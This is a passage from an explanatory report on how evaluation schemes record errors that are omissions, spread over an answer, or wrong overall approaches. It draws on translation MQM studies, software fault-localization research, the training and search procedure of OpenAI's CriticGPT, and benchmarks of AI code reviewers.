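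Some measures of error detection leave out omissions by accident. Liu and colleagues test AI models on span precision, the share of model-marked characters that fall inside human highlights. The model marks errors by adding tags to the original translation, where a dropped phrase has no characters to tag. Because precision doesn't count missed errors, a model could leave all 1,914 Cantonese omissions unmarked without lowering its span precision. Missing them would be more likely to lower its result on their other test, which compares total scores from models and humans.

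### Two conventions in one collection

Mixing ways of marking missing content causes further problems. Bao and colleagues found that in an influential set of MQM annotations of machine translations from 2020, annotators had marked some omissions in the translation, after adding the missing words. In the 2021 set, annotators marked omissions in the source. In one example, a Chinese sentence mentions schools and kindergartens opening, but the translation mentions only the schools. Under one convention, the annotator adds "and kindergartens" to the English and highlights it, while under the other, the annotator highlights the same words in the Chinese.

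A person can easily see that these are the same error. A program that looks for omissions only in the source finds only the second mark, so it treats the first translation as complete. Bao and colleagues hired two professional annotators to move the Chinese–English marks to the source. They left the English–German ones alone because nobody on the team had the expertise to check them.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, had already run into this problem while testing a program that detects omissions. They note that the human annotations don't consistently show where omissions and additions occur, so they counted a detection as correct if any of the original raters had reported an omission anywhere in the same segment. By this standard, highlighting "um zwölf Uhr" (at noon) in the clinic's sentence would count as correct, although the translation includes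 the hour and drops the day.

### Finding the missing words automatically

Vamvas and Sennrich's method works by deleting parts of the source. A translation model first estimates how probable the English sentence is, given the full German one. The program then removes a phrase from the German and has the model estimate the probability again. If "The clinic closes at noon" becomes more probable without *freitags* ("on Fridays"), the English probably didn't translate that word, and the program highlights it.

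The score is the average log-probability of the words (strictly, tokens) in the translation Y, given the source X:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₍before i₎)

The program tries deleting only unbroken phrases that contain a noun, a main verb, a number or another word with content of its own, and it uses grammatical analysis to find them.

Vamvas and Sennrich hired two language experts for each language pair because the existing marks couldn't show whether the program had highlighted the right words. Each expert looked at about 700 highlighted spans, some of which marked additions rather than omissions. For omissions, word-level precision was 36.3 percent in English–German and 13.8 percent in Chinese–English. Counting highlights of other translation errors as correct raised the figures to 39.4 and 19.5 percent. Even then, roughly three in five highlights were false alarms in English–German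 and four in five in Chinese–English.

English–German precision was unexpectedly higher on the stricter test. On the earlier test, where a highlight anywhere in the right segment was enough, it was only 22.3 percent. The two tests count different units, but one likely reason for the difference is that the original raters had missed real omissions, so correct detections were counted as false alarms. Vamvas and Sennrich print examples that all three original raters had overlooked.

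Bao and colleagues tested the same program a year later, after moving the Chinese–English marks, and the two language pairs ranked in the opposite order. The program's precision for omissions was 47.8 percent in Chinese–English and 13.3 percent in English–German. Most of this reversal could come from how common omissions were in the two test sets, rather than from the relabelling. Random guessing gave a precision of 14.6 percent in Chinese–English and 0.6 percent in English–German, so the program's precision was about 3 times that of guessing in Chinese–English and about 22 times in English–German. They also tested only translations already known to contain an addition or omission, and gave more weight to words that several annotators had marked.

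So these percentages can't be compared to measure progress over time. Bao and colleagues report that their own trained model did better than the earlier methods on the corrected data. All of these programs predate the current generation of language models. Omission detectors are still hard to test, because one can score badly even when it correctly identifies an omission, if the human annotators marked that omission elsewhere or never noticed it.

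### When a proof skips a step

Solutions to mathematics problems often come in numbered steps, which look like ready-made spans. Some datasets for training AI models to check mathematics label every step, and others record only the first wrong one, but neither method can label a missing step directly because it has no number.

Take a short proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n:

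1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 3.
3. Therefore the product is a multiple of 6.

All three lines are true, but the third doesn't follow from the second. For example, 9 is a multiple of 3 but not of 6. The proof also needs the step that at least one of the three numbers is even, which makes the product a multiple of 2.

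Which step is the first wrong one depends on what "wrong" means. If it means false, no step is wrong, and the proof is recorded as having no errors. If it means that a step doesn't follow from what comes before, the first wrong step is line 3. The second definition is better because it at least records the problem, but it assigns the gap to a line that will appear unchanged in the corrected proof. The labelling instructions have to define "wrong", because two labellers who understand the mathematics equally well could otherwise give different answers.

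Anyone who reads the label later has a similar difficulty. A student who reads "Line 3 is wrong" might look for a number that breaks the rule, but none exists. A model trained on the label has to learn that the same sentence is bad after line 2 but good after a line about even numbers. It might learn this because its input includes the earlier lines, but the label doesn't identify what was missing.

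It is sometimes fair to mark the line after a gap as the error. Suppose a student solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x and concludes that x = 5. The missing step is a check that x isn't zero, which is the other solution. The division is a mistake that no added sentence could justify for every solution, whereas one more sentence would complete the proof about multiples of 6. A record of the first wrong step doesn't distinguish between the two gaps.

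A gap at the end is harder to record with this kind of label. For example, a proof that n² + n is always even might correctly show that the claim holds when n is even, and then stop. The odd case is missing, but every written step is correct, and there is no later step to mark as the error. If the instructions allow only a step number or "no error", with no verdict on the whole solution, an honest labeller has to choose "no error".

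A teacher who marks the proof out of ten can take off points for the gap without choosing a line. The number of points depends on who the proof is for. A mathematician writing for other mathematicians could reasonably skip the remark about even numbers, but a student in a first course on proofs probably couldn't. The teacher can also decide in advance that showing the product is even earns two points, which gives the missing step its own entry on the marking sheet.

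Labellers could avoid blaming line 3 by labelling the gaps between steps, as translation researchers label the gaps between words. They would still need a rule about position, since the missing remark about even numbers could go before or after line 2.

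## How can an error spread over an answer, or a wrong approach, be recorded?

Collections of past software bugs give a rough idea of how often a flaw is confined to one place, because they store each bug with the change that fixed it. Defects4J is a commonly used set of real bugs from open-source Java programs. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) reports that 76 percent of its fixes touch more than one statement, and 30 percent add new code instead of changing existing code.

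In *Are Faults Localizable?* (2012), Lucia, Thung and colleagues examined 374 bugs in three other Java programs. A third of the bugs were on a single line, and 83 percent covered at most ten lines. About 10 percent covered more than 25 lines, according to *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016), a survey of tools that search for faulty code. In both collections, most bugs involve more than one place, but usually not many more.

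These figures don't directly give us a rate of distributed errors. If a programmer misspells a variable's name in four places, the fix has four parts, but a reader can spot the mistake in any one of them. Some Defects4J entries also contain several independent bugs. On the other hand, a bug collection probably contains few wrong overall approaches, because a team that discovers one is more likely to rewrite the program than to patch it. The 30 percent figure for missing code is closer to the measure we need, since it counts omissions as this report defines them. We don't have a comparable count for AI answers in ordinary prose.

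### Scoring a guess when no line is wrong

A fault-localization tool runs a program's tests and ranks its statements by how suspicious they look. A statement that runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones ranks near the top. Researchers usually evaluate the ranking with the EXAM score, n/N, where n is the faulty statement's rank and N is the number of statements in the program. If the faulty statement comes 20th in a program of 1,000, the score is 0.02, meaning a programmer working down the list would read 2 percent of the program to reach it.

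This doesn't work as it stands if a bug has four faulty statements, or none. For bugs with several faulty statements, Pearson and colleagues calculated the score in three ways, requiring the tool to find any one of the statements, half of them, or all of them. Their comparisons between tools were much the same each time.

For missing code, they listed by hand every place where the new code could go. In one bug from Google's Closure compiler, a function makes a series of checks but lacks one it needs. The programmer put the new check after the existing ones, but it would have worked just as well before or between them, so a tool gets credit for pointing to any of the three places. In a longer version of the paper, *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), they explain that the ideal guess is the statement just after the gap. When the gap is at the end of a function, only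 a closing brace follows it, and many tools never rank braces. The researchers therefore also accept the last existing statement.

The same rule would suit the clinic's missing backup. A critic could get credit for a comment on line 1, 2 or 4, because a backup would make sense before any of them. But a tool can get credit this way for pointing to a suitable place that it ranked highly for another reason, so the scorer also has to read a critic's comment.

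Pearson and colleagues' main result suggests that testing critics on planted errors may not show how they perform on real ones. Earlier studies had mostly compared tools on artificial bugs, which usually change a single statement. Pearson and colleagues confirmed 70 percent of the earlier comparisons on artificial bugs, but none on 310 real bugs. On the real bugs, four in ten comparisons were reversed and the rest showed no significant difference. Real bugs differ from artificial ones in more than the number of statements involved, so we can't attribute the whole discrepancy to the use of single-statement bugs.

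### The fix may be somewhere else

All these studies use the fix to locate the fault, but a bug can have more than one correct fix. *An Anatomy of 488 Faults from Defects4J* (van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a line that returned "not a number" in one case and infinity in the other, when it should have returned "not a number" in both. The programmer removed the test that separated the two cases, but replacing infinity with "not a number" would also have worked, without changing the test. Someone who looks only at the actual fix would conclude that the test was wrong.

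Lucia and colleagues also point out that the lines changed to fix a fault are often not the lines that caused it, since a programmer may move code just to make room for the repair. They therefore read every fix and marked the lines they thought were responsible.

Lines 4 and 6 of the clinic's plan contradict each other about when the old system closes, and the clinic could likewise fix this by changing either line. The record of changes would then show an error only in the line the clinic changed. A dataset that takes its error locations from corrected answers will contain many locations that depend on this kind of arbitrary choice.

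### Link, pick one, label or explain

An annotator who wants to record that contradiction could link the two lines. Most annotation formats have no room for this. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, define an annotation as ⟨s, e, c, r⟩, with one start, one end, a category and an optional reason. A linked annotation needs a list of starts and ends:

⟨{(s₁, e₁), (s₂, e₂)}, c, r⟩

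Attaching one comment to several passages takes only a small change to the software, and some error categories clearly need it. In the Scarecrow framework, from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), crowd workers mark problems in machine-written text, including redundancy and self-contradiction. In its example of a contradiction, the railway company Amtrak plans to lay off many employees but has no plans to cut their hours. A rater may well object that a company can lay off employees without cutting hours. If both halves are highlighted under one comment, the rater can at least see what the annotator was comparing, and the error counts once.

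Linking is less useful for the decision to retype 40,000 records. An annotator could link lines 1 to 3, but those lines agree with one another. They conflict with the old system's ability to export a file, which the plan never mentions.

Another option is to mark one representative span and explain the rest in the comment. This works with existing software and counts each error once, but it can bias the data. When Lucia and colleagues couldn't tell exactly which lines were at fault, for example because the fix added a condition, they marked only one or a few lines. They deliberately chose this as the cautious option because their study argues that many bugs are not local. As a result, their figures make bugs look more local than they are, and training a critic on representative spans would unintentionally introduce the same bias.

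A whole-answer label, such as "wrong approach: yes", has a category but no position. Labels are easy to count and to compare between raters, and a developer can train a model on them. But a label alone is nearly useless to the person who has to rewrite the answer, because it doesn't include a better approach.

The remaining option is a free comment on the whole answer. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), raters chose between a published translation of a paragraph and one from Google Translate, and justified the choice in two or three sentences. They strongly preferred the published translations. They complained mainly that the machine translated too literally and made discourse errors, which concern how sentences fit together. Neither complaint has to be tied to a particular span. But the researchers had to sort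 the errors into five rough groups before they could describe what the professional translators had objected to. A free comment can hold the whole argument for exporting the records, but someone has to read it before it can be combined with other comments.

I would record the contradiction with linked spans, and the retyping with a whole-answer label and a free comment. Neither method works for a critic that must quote exactly one passage, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT concentrated on errors it could point to in one place.

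### Different errors at different lengths

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built a training method around the idea that different errors belong to different lengths of text. A small language model answered questions using a set of passages, and workers recorded its errors in three categories:

- Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence belong to a sub-sentence, which is a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons.
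- Incorrect or unverifiable facts belong to a sentence.
- Missing information belongs only to the whole answer.

For missing information, the workers labeled the whole answer and also marked the passage sentences that contained what was missing. The lengths for the other two categories came from a test of agreement, in which pairs of workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries for an error but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sub-sentence or sentence contained one.

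The researchers then trained three reward models, which predict human judgments and turn them into scores for training. Each reward arrives at the end of the stretch of text it concerns. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, the reward at token t is:

r_t = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j)

Here k is the error category and j is a segment of the length used for that category. The term 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) is 1 if t is the last token in that segment and 0 otherwise. Rₖ is the reward model's score for the segment, given the question x and the answer y, and wₖ is the category's weight. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

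For an answer of three sentences, each with two sub-sentences, the relevance model gives six scores of +1 or −1, the factual model gives three, and the completeness model gives one number at the end. Correcting a false sentence raises the total reward by 1.0, because its weighted factual score goes from −0.5 to +0.5. The completeness score has no fixed range, but its average on the test questions rose by 0.19 over training, which is worth only about 0.06 after weighting. A longer answer also gets more relevance and factual rewards, but still only one for completeness.

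Even so, the single reward had an effect. Removing the completeness model made answers shorter and lowered their average completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12. Removing the relevance model instead raised completeness to 0.74, because the model being trained copied long stretches of the passages and its answers grew by about three-quarters. Recording a whole-answer error separately therefore let it influence training, but how much depended on the other rewards.

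In human comparisons, answers from this method were more complete than answers from a model trained on ordinary preferences in 19.5 percent of cases, less complete in 9.5 percent, and tied in the rest. The completeness model correctly predicted the kind of judgment it was trained on 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for a model trained on overall preference. This suggests that a specific question about the whole answer is easier to learn from than a general question about which answer is better.

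The scheme has no category for a wrong overall approach, though. Lines 1 to 3 of the clinic's plan could receive full marks for relevance. The answers were short and the model was small even by 2023 standards, so we don't know how the three rewards would balance in a long plan or report.

### Six typos against one bad plan

The usual weights, 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, also appear in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), and they can give the better plan a worse score. If the retyping is recorded as one major error, and the clinic's plan's other flaws are ignored, that plan loses 5 points. A second plan that exports the records properly but has six minor spelling mistakes loses 6.

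| Plan | What the annotator marks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Export, with six spelling mistakes | Six minor errors | 6 |
| Retyping | Line 2, as one major error | 5 |
| Retyping | Lines 1, 2 and 3, as three major errors | 15 |
| Retyping, with a separate line for each of 20 working days | Each of the 20 lines, as a major error | 100 |

In the first two rows, the clinic would be told to prefer the plan in which six people type for four weeks. The last three rows describe the same mistake, but the penalty depends on how many lines the writer happened to use and whether the annotator marks a cause once or marks everything that follows from it.

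Adjusting for length brings in another problem. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, use this score:

score = −(25 × non-translations + 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors) / number of sentences

Dividing the penalty by length makes sense for spelling mistakes, because six of them are less annoying in a long document than in a short one. But if the annotator marks the retyping once in a plan of seven sentences, the penalty is 5/7, or about 0.71 points. If the writer expands the same plan to 35 sentences, the penalty falls to 5/35, or about 0.14, although the clinic still has to type 40,000 records.

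### What readers of novels prefer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the better translation gets the better score under this kind of scoring. They collected 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary books in four language pairs, with published human translations and translations by nine machine systems. Four students marked errors in all the translations under the MQM scheme and gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 6. For a sample of paragraphs, the students compared four or five translations side by side, without knowing their sources, and chose the best and the worst. Four professional translators also worked on a sample, highlighting good and bad passages freely instead of using the MQM categories.

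The researchers assumed that a sound method should usually rank the published translation above the best machine systems. This is how often each method did so:

| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors | about 42% | 62.8% |
| Overall score from 0 to 6 | about 42% | 94.4% |
| Choosing best and worst | about 82% | 100% |

The professionals' results are the best evidence here that adding up error marks can miss something. When they scored each translation as a whole, they almost always put the human translator first, but the human translator came out ahead on their error marks less than two-thirds of the time. A literal translation can be dull to read even if every sentence is correct, and a freer one gives an annotator more to question. Zhang and colleagues found that the machine translations were more literal and less varied than the human ones. When a language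 model marked the MQM errors instead, the human translation came out ahead only 9.6 percent of the time, and the model mostly reported errors of accuracy.

However, the students' overall scores were no better than their error marks, so the format alone can't explain the difference. Some of the advantage of choosing best and worst also comes from how ties are counted. Two translations with no marked errors get the same score, which the researchers count as a failure to prefer the human translation, while a rater who has to name a best translation can't produce a tie. The groups were also small, with one main student per language pair and samples limited by the professionals' available time.

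Other studies found that error marking agreed more closely with overall judgment, or was even better at recognising the better text. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared ways of evaluating news translation. Professional translators marked errors using MQM, and the totals ranked the human translations first by a large margin. Crowd workers, who gave overall ratings, tended to prefer literal translations that were easy to rate, and ranked some of the human translations low.

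Agreement is possible for literature too. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had language models revise their own translations of literary documents. Annotators marked errors and gave separate overall scores, and the versions were also compared directly in a separate set of judgments. Both approaches found that revision mainly improved fluency. The revised version was preferred for fluency in 98 percent of the direct comparisons, but opinions about its faithfulness to the original were much more mixed. A sum of marked errors should capture fluency well, since awkward writing can be marked sentence by sentence. The clinic's plan is different because each of its sentences about typing is fine.

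### Can better weights fix the sum?

The retyping plan won partly because its flaw had the wrong weight. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a non-translation already carries a penalty of 25 points, as much as five major errors. If a wrong approach carried the same penalty, the plan with six spelling mistakes would win easily, and it would take 26 such mistakes to reverse the result.

The larger weight makes double counting worse, because an annotator who marks lines 1, 2 and 3 now subtracts 75 points. The scheme therefore needs a rule that a wrong approach counts once per answer. It should also subtract those points after dividing by length, so that a longer plan doesn't dilute them. With these rules, the error is a whole-answer label with a point penalty, even if the software still requires a highlight.

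A single penalty won't suit every wrong approach either. Retyping the records is slow and will introduce mistakes, but it will get the clinic's appointments into the new system. A plan to delete the old records and ask patients to book again is much worse. The scheme could have several levels of severity for the whole answer, as it does for spans. Raters would then have to judge how much of the plan is worth saving, which is close to giving it an overall score.

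Asking for that score directly is simpler. Annotators in Kocmi et al. and Tan et al. give one after marking errors. A rater who notices the retyping can give the clinic's plan 20 out of 100, with one highlight or none. But the students' overall scores did not reflect most of what the professionals saw, which suggests that a rater may not notice it. A developer who sees a 20 also can't tell whether the plan used a bad method or was full of small mistakes, unless the rater adds a sentence about the export file.

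## Does requiring a quotation steer AI critics toward local defects?

CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in June 2024, is the best-documented critic that had to attach its comments to quotations. It was a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in Python code written by ChatGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a design for simpler tasks that wasn't suitable for deployment. But OpenAI published the training procedure in detail, so we can look for stages that favored local flaws over omissions or a wrong overall approach.

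### From an inserted bug to a reward

For CriticGPT's main tests, McAleese and colleagues kept only the largest block of code in each answer, so the review couldn't catch a warning missing from ChatGPT's explanation. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, which left little room for distant passages to contradict each other.

Most of the training data came from a process the researchers call tampering, in which contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. Tampering can produce omissions, because a contractor can delete something, such as the line that checks a password. A wrong overall approach is harder to insert, because the contractor would have to rewrite most of the program.

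The researchers also asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. If omissions are harder for critics to catch, this rule would have led contractors to choose more of them. The paper doesn't sort the inserted bugs into omissions and commissions, so we don't know how many of each the critic was given.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the broken program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, a form asked:

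- whether it included the inserted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and further training pushed CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

A critic could therefore earn credit for pointing out a missing step that nobody had planted. But the rater had a written description only of the planted bug and had to judge any other problem without one.

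The researchers had a good reason to supply that description. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique included the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that disagreement between raters was the cause. But the benefit comes from having a description, and the bug doesn't have to be local. If a contractor had deleted a backup step and written that down, raters could probably have agreed on whether a critique caught the omission.

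### Twenty-eight critiques, one winner

After training, OpenAI added a search that produced longer critiques, called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works in four rounds:

1. The search supplies the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to begin by highlighting something. The model completes the critique four times.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
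3. If the last paragraph of a kept critique has no highlight, the search deletes that paragraph. It then supplies another opening mark, and the model continues each critique four times, which gives eight new ones.
4. The search keeps the best two again and repeats the process until it has finished four rounds.

With n continuations, k critiques kept and d rounds, the number of candidates is:

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

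The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of:

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose two critiques of the clinic's plan reach this last step. The first has two highlights. Under line 2 it argues that the clinic should export its records instead of retyping them, and under line 4 it points out the missing backup. The second has four highlights, which correct the opening date and make three small complaints about wording. The reward model gives the first critique 1.9 and the second 1.5. If the length modifier is 0.3, the totals are:

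- First critique: 1.9 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.5
- Second critique: 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.7

The search picks the second, although the reward model scored the first higher. With a modifier of 0.1, the first would win, 2.1 to 1.9, and at 0.2 they would tie. The numbers in this example are invented. OpenAI describes its four settings by the length of the critiques they produced, which for the trained critic was between two and five highlights on average.

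The bonus depends on the number of highlights, not their subject, so four serious comments would earn as much as four trivial ones. But a critic can earn more from a problem that can be split into several comments. The contradiction between lines 4 and 6 earns one bonus as a single comment and two if the critic posts it on both lines. The export argument covers three lines of the plan but earns only one bonus.

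The search puts unanchored comments at a more direct disadvantage when it deletes paragraphs. Suppose a first-round critique highlights "15 June" and ends with a paragraph about the missing backup. If that critique is one of the best two, the search removes the paragraph before continuing. The original version remains among the 28 candidates, but it has only one highlight. A similar paragraph could also appear in the last round, and it would not be removed.

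OpenAI's three published samples all end with an unhighlighted sentence that only tells the reader the issues above need fixing. The researchers probably added the deletion step to remove such endings so that the model could write another comment.

### What the researchers measured

These features make a preference for local flaws likely, but McAleese and colleagues did not measure that preference directly. They compared how well critics caught inserted bugs with how comprehensive their critiques were on naturally occurring bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, the trained critic did better on the inserted bugs. They report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

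This is good evidence that the training data narrowed the critic. But the paper doesn't name the neglected types, so we can't tell whether they were omissions, distributed errors or unusual bugs on a single line. The result also comes from the version without the search. Adding the search generally improved both measures, so forcing extra highlights doesn't seem to have narrowed the critic further. That conclusion depends on raters, who could themselves overlook an omission when judging whether a critique was comprehensive.

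CriticGPT was useful despite these limits. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

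OpenAI left the study of bugs that span many lines to future work, so the published results can't show whether CriticGPT missed more of them than a critic that didn't have to quote passages would have.

### A missing check that could be quoted

One of the published samples shows that a critic can report an omission by quoting a nearby line. A programmer wrote two short functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. The encryption tool returns the scrambled message and an authentication tag, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. The program discards the tag, and its decryption function never makes the check. CriticGPT commented on the line that produces the tag and warned that ignoring the tag leaves the message's integrity unverified.

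The comment is correct. The paper warns that at least one comment on this program is a hallucination, but that is more likely to be a complaint about the software library's name. The comment also shows the usual weakness of attaching an omission to an existing line. The highlighted line is in the encryption function, while the missing check belongs in the decryption function. A programmer who changes only the highlighted code could save the tag and still not check it.

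This omission was easier to tie to a passage than most because the programmer had to write something where the tag would go. The programmer used an underscore, which by convention marks a value the program won't use. A critic reading line by line would come across that underscore, but nothing in the clinic's plan marks the missing backup.

### The experiment that is missing

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied only whether a critic had to quote the answer. Such an experiment could give one model the same flawed answers under two instructions, one requiring a quotation with every comment and the other also allowing general comments, with the same limit on the number of comments. If the model reported the missing backup only under the second instruction, the quotation requirement was suppressing that comment. If it reported the missing backup under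 neither, the cause would more likely be a failure to detect the omission or an effect of training. Distinguishing between those would require training two critics with different rewards.

Two studies come close to answering this question. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a teacher model reads a critique and then scores a student model's reasoning. The researchers removed either the quotations or the reasons from critiques written by GPT-5.2. For one small student model working on mathematics, removing the quotations made the scores worse at showing both where an error was and how to correct it. Removing the reasons clearly made them worse only at showing how to correct it. The quotations therefore helped the teacher, but the test can't show which flaws GPT-5.2 left out, because it had already decided what to report before the researchers removed anything.

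The other, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), had models find mistakes in their own reasoning. The models had more trouble quoting the exact erroneous text than naming a numbered step. This suggests that requiring a quotation makes a flaw harder to point out even when it has a location, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

McAleese and colleagues tried another way to find out whether critics notice flaws they don't report. They trained classifiers to distinguish tampered programs from intact ones, hoping to compare what a model could detect with what it wrote in a critique. But the classifiers measured this ability poorly. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time.

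### Reviewers that comment on changed lines

Current code-review tools offer much more evidence, though it is less controlled. Some build the anchor into the whole review process. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's tool, in which a separate agent reviews each changed file and must supply a piece of code with every comment. Software looks for that code first among the changed lines, then in the rest of the file, and finally uses a model to find a better match. An agent may read other files, but its instructions forbid it to comment on them.

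Under this arrangement, an agent can still report some omissions. If the programmer changed one file but forgot a matching change required elsewhere, the agent can say so beside the change the programmer made. The arrangement is less suited to contradictions between two changed files, because a different agent reviews each file. Both agents might report the problem, or each might leave it to the other.

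A last step removes comments that the changed code directly contradicts. It can't add comments, so, as with Chen and colleagues' deletion-only reviews, it can't recover problems the agents missed. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the tool found 20.0 percent of the problems that experts had confirmed, compared with 28.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. But 33.9 percent of the tool's comments matched an expert's, compared with 7.2 percent for Claude Code, which made nearly seven times as many comments. The two tools differ in too many ways for us to conclude that the anchor made the tool find fewer problems.

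The benchmark in that comparison accepts an AI comment only if it raises the same concern as an expert's comment at the same place in the code, so a tool that reports a missing test beside a different line may get no credit. *AACR-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also includes a prompt that tells an AI reviewer to post an inline comment for each issue and to exclude anything "requiring interpretation or judgment calls". Objections to an overall approach nearly always require judgment, so this prompt would discourage them even if it allowed general comments.

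People who use the same format don't restrict themselves in the same way. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation began with a comment on a specific block of changed code. More than 95 percent of the AI comments suggested an improvement to the code or reported a defect. About half of the human comments also suggested improvements, but 31 percent of human comments on human-written code asked about its context or purpose. Asking why a change removes a component, for example, can challenge the whole approach even when the comment is attached to a single line.

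The AI tools also differed widely. Defect reports made up 99 percent of comments from Cursor's reviewer and 20 percent of those from Claude Code. Both tools commented on blocks of changed code, so the anchor can't explain the difference. The tools' instructions and training are more likely causes. However, Zhong and colleagues left out comments on the change as a whole, where some tools may have made broader points.

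AI reviewers don't always prefer small defects, either. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) examined 2,000 AI-written reviews from a working system and found that 16.2 percent concerned code design, compared with 3.6 percent of human reviews. Only 2.0 percent concerned security, compared with 19.1 percent for humans. Design often involves several parts of a program, so we'd expect the AI reviews to address it less often than human reviews if AI reviewers focused on local flaws. But the paper suggests that many of the design comments may not have been accurate or practical, so the system wasn't necessarily good at finding wrong approaches.

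### Do AI reviewers overlook missing content?

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) has the most direct figures on omissions. It covers changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. These files are prose, so a reviewer can't run tests to find out whether a necessary rule is missing.

The researchers first sorted the comments that people and AI tools had left on such changes. They then gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the full project, and counted how many of the human reviewers' confirmed concerns each one found:

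| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Found by OpenCode | Found by Claude Code | Found by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 (4.2%) | 22 of 648 (3.4%) | 5 of 648 (0.8%) |
| Formatting or spelling | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 (2.6%) | 0 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| A rule that shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 (5.1%) | 5 of 98 (5.1%) | 1 of 98 (1.0%) |
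| All concerns | – | – | 75 of 1,912 (3.9%) | 62 of 1,912 (3.2%) | 25 of 1,912 (1.3%) |

The shares of comments suggest that AI critics have a strong bias against pointing out omissions. Even without comments that made no criticism, such as bare approvals and summaries of the change, about 33 percent of human comments point out missing content, compared with 9 percent of AI comments.

But the controlled test doesn't show a weakness specific to omissions. All three reviewers found missing content at about the same extremely low rate as other concerns. They found even fewer of the formatting problems that people had pointed out, although AI tools often comment on formatting. Yang and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are especially likely to miss concerns about whether a rule should exist, but OpenCode and Claude Code each found a slightly larger share of those concerns than of concerns overall.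 With only five successes apiece, these small differences don't mean much.

The test was strict because an AI reviewer got credit only for raising a concern that a human reviewer had already raised. Valid new findings earned no credit. The location of a comment didn't affect its score, so the results suggest that these tools would miss most of the concerns that human reviewers raise in any format, and that their comments are mostly about other things.

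AI review agents also have trouble detecting defects in ordinary code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents found only about a third of known defects, though the researchers had judged these defects detectable in review and the agents could use the whole project. Adding a box for general comments isn't likely to help with most of the defects the agents missed.

### Which comments are worth making?

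Tool makers have practical reasons to favour comments that people can check quickly. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that programmers were more likely to act on AI comments attached to specific code than on comments about a file or the whole change. The researchers read 30 of the 208 whole-change comments, and programmers had ignored most of those 30. The whole-change comments came from different tools and may have been worse, so their position isn't the only possible explanation. Even so, a developer who trains a critic on the comments that programmers act on will teach it to comment more on specific code.

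The way researchers measure success can also steer critics toward local defects. Zhong and colleagues count a suggested code change as adopted only if a later revision alters the exact line where the reviewer posted it. A suggestion that leads the programmer to add missing code in another file therefore counts as rejected.

OpenAI's later code reviewer, which has access to the whole project and can run its code, makes the trade-off explicit. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to show the findings that maximize:

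P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P is a probability and each C is a cost. Suppose we measure the costs in hours of the clinic's time and consider three possible comments on its plan. These figures are invented, with a false alarm costing two hours in each case:

| Comment | Chance it is correct | Hours saved if correct | Hours to check | Expected value |
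|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening date is wrong | 95% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| There is no trial import | 40% | 10 | 3 | −0.2 |
| There is no backup | 40% | 200 | 3 | 75.8 |

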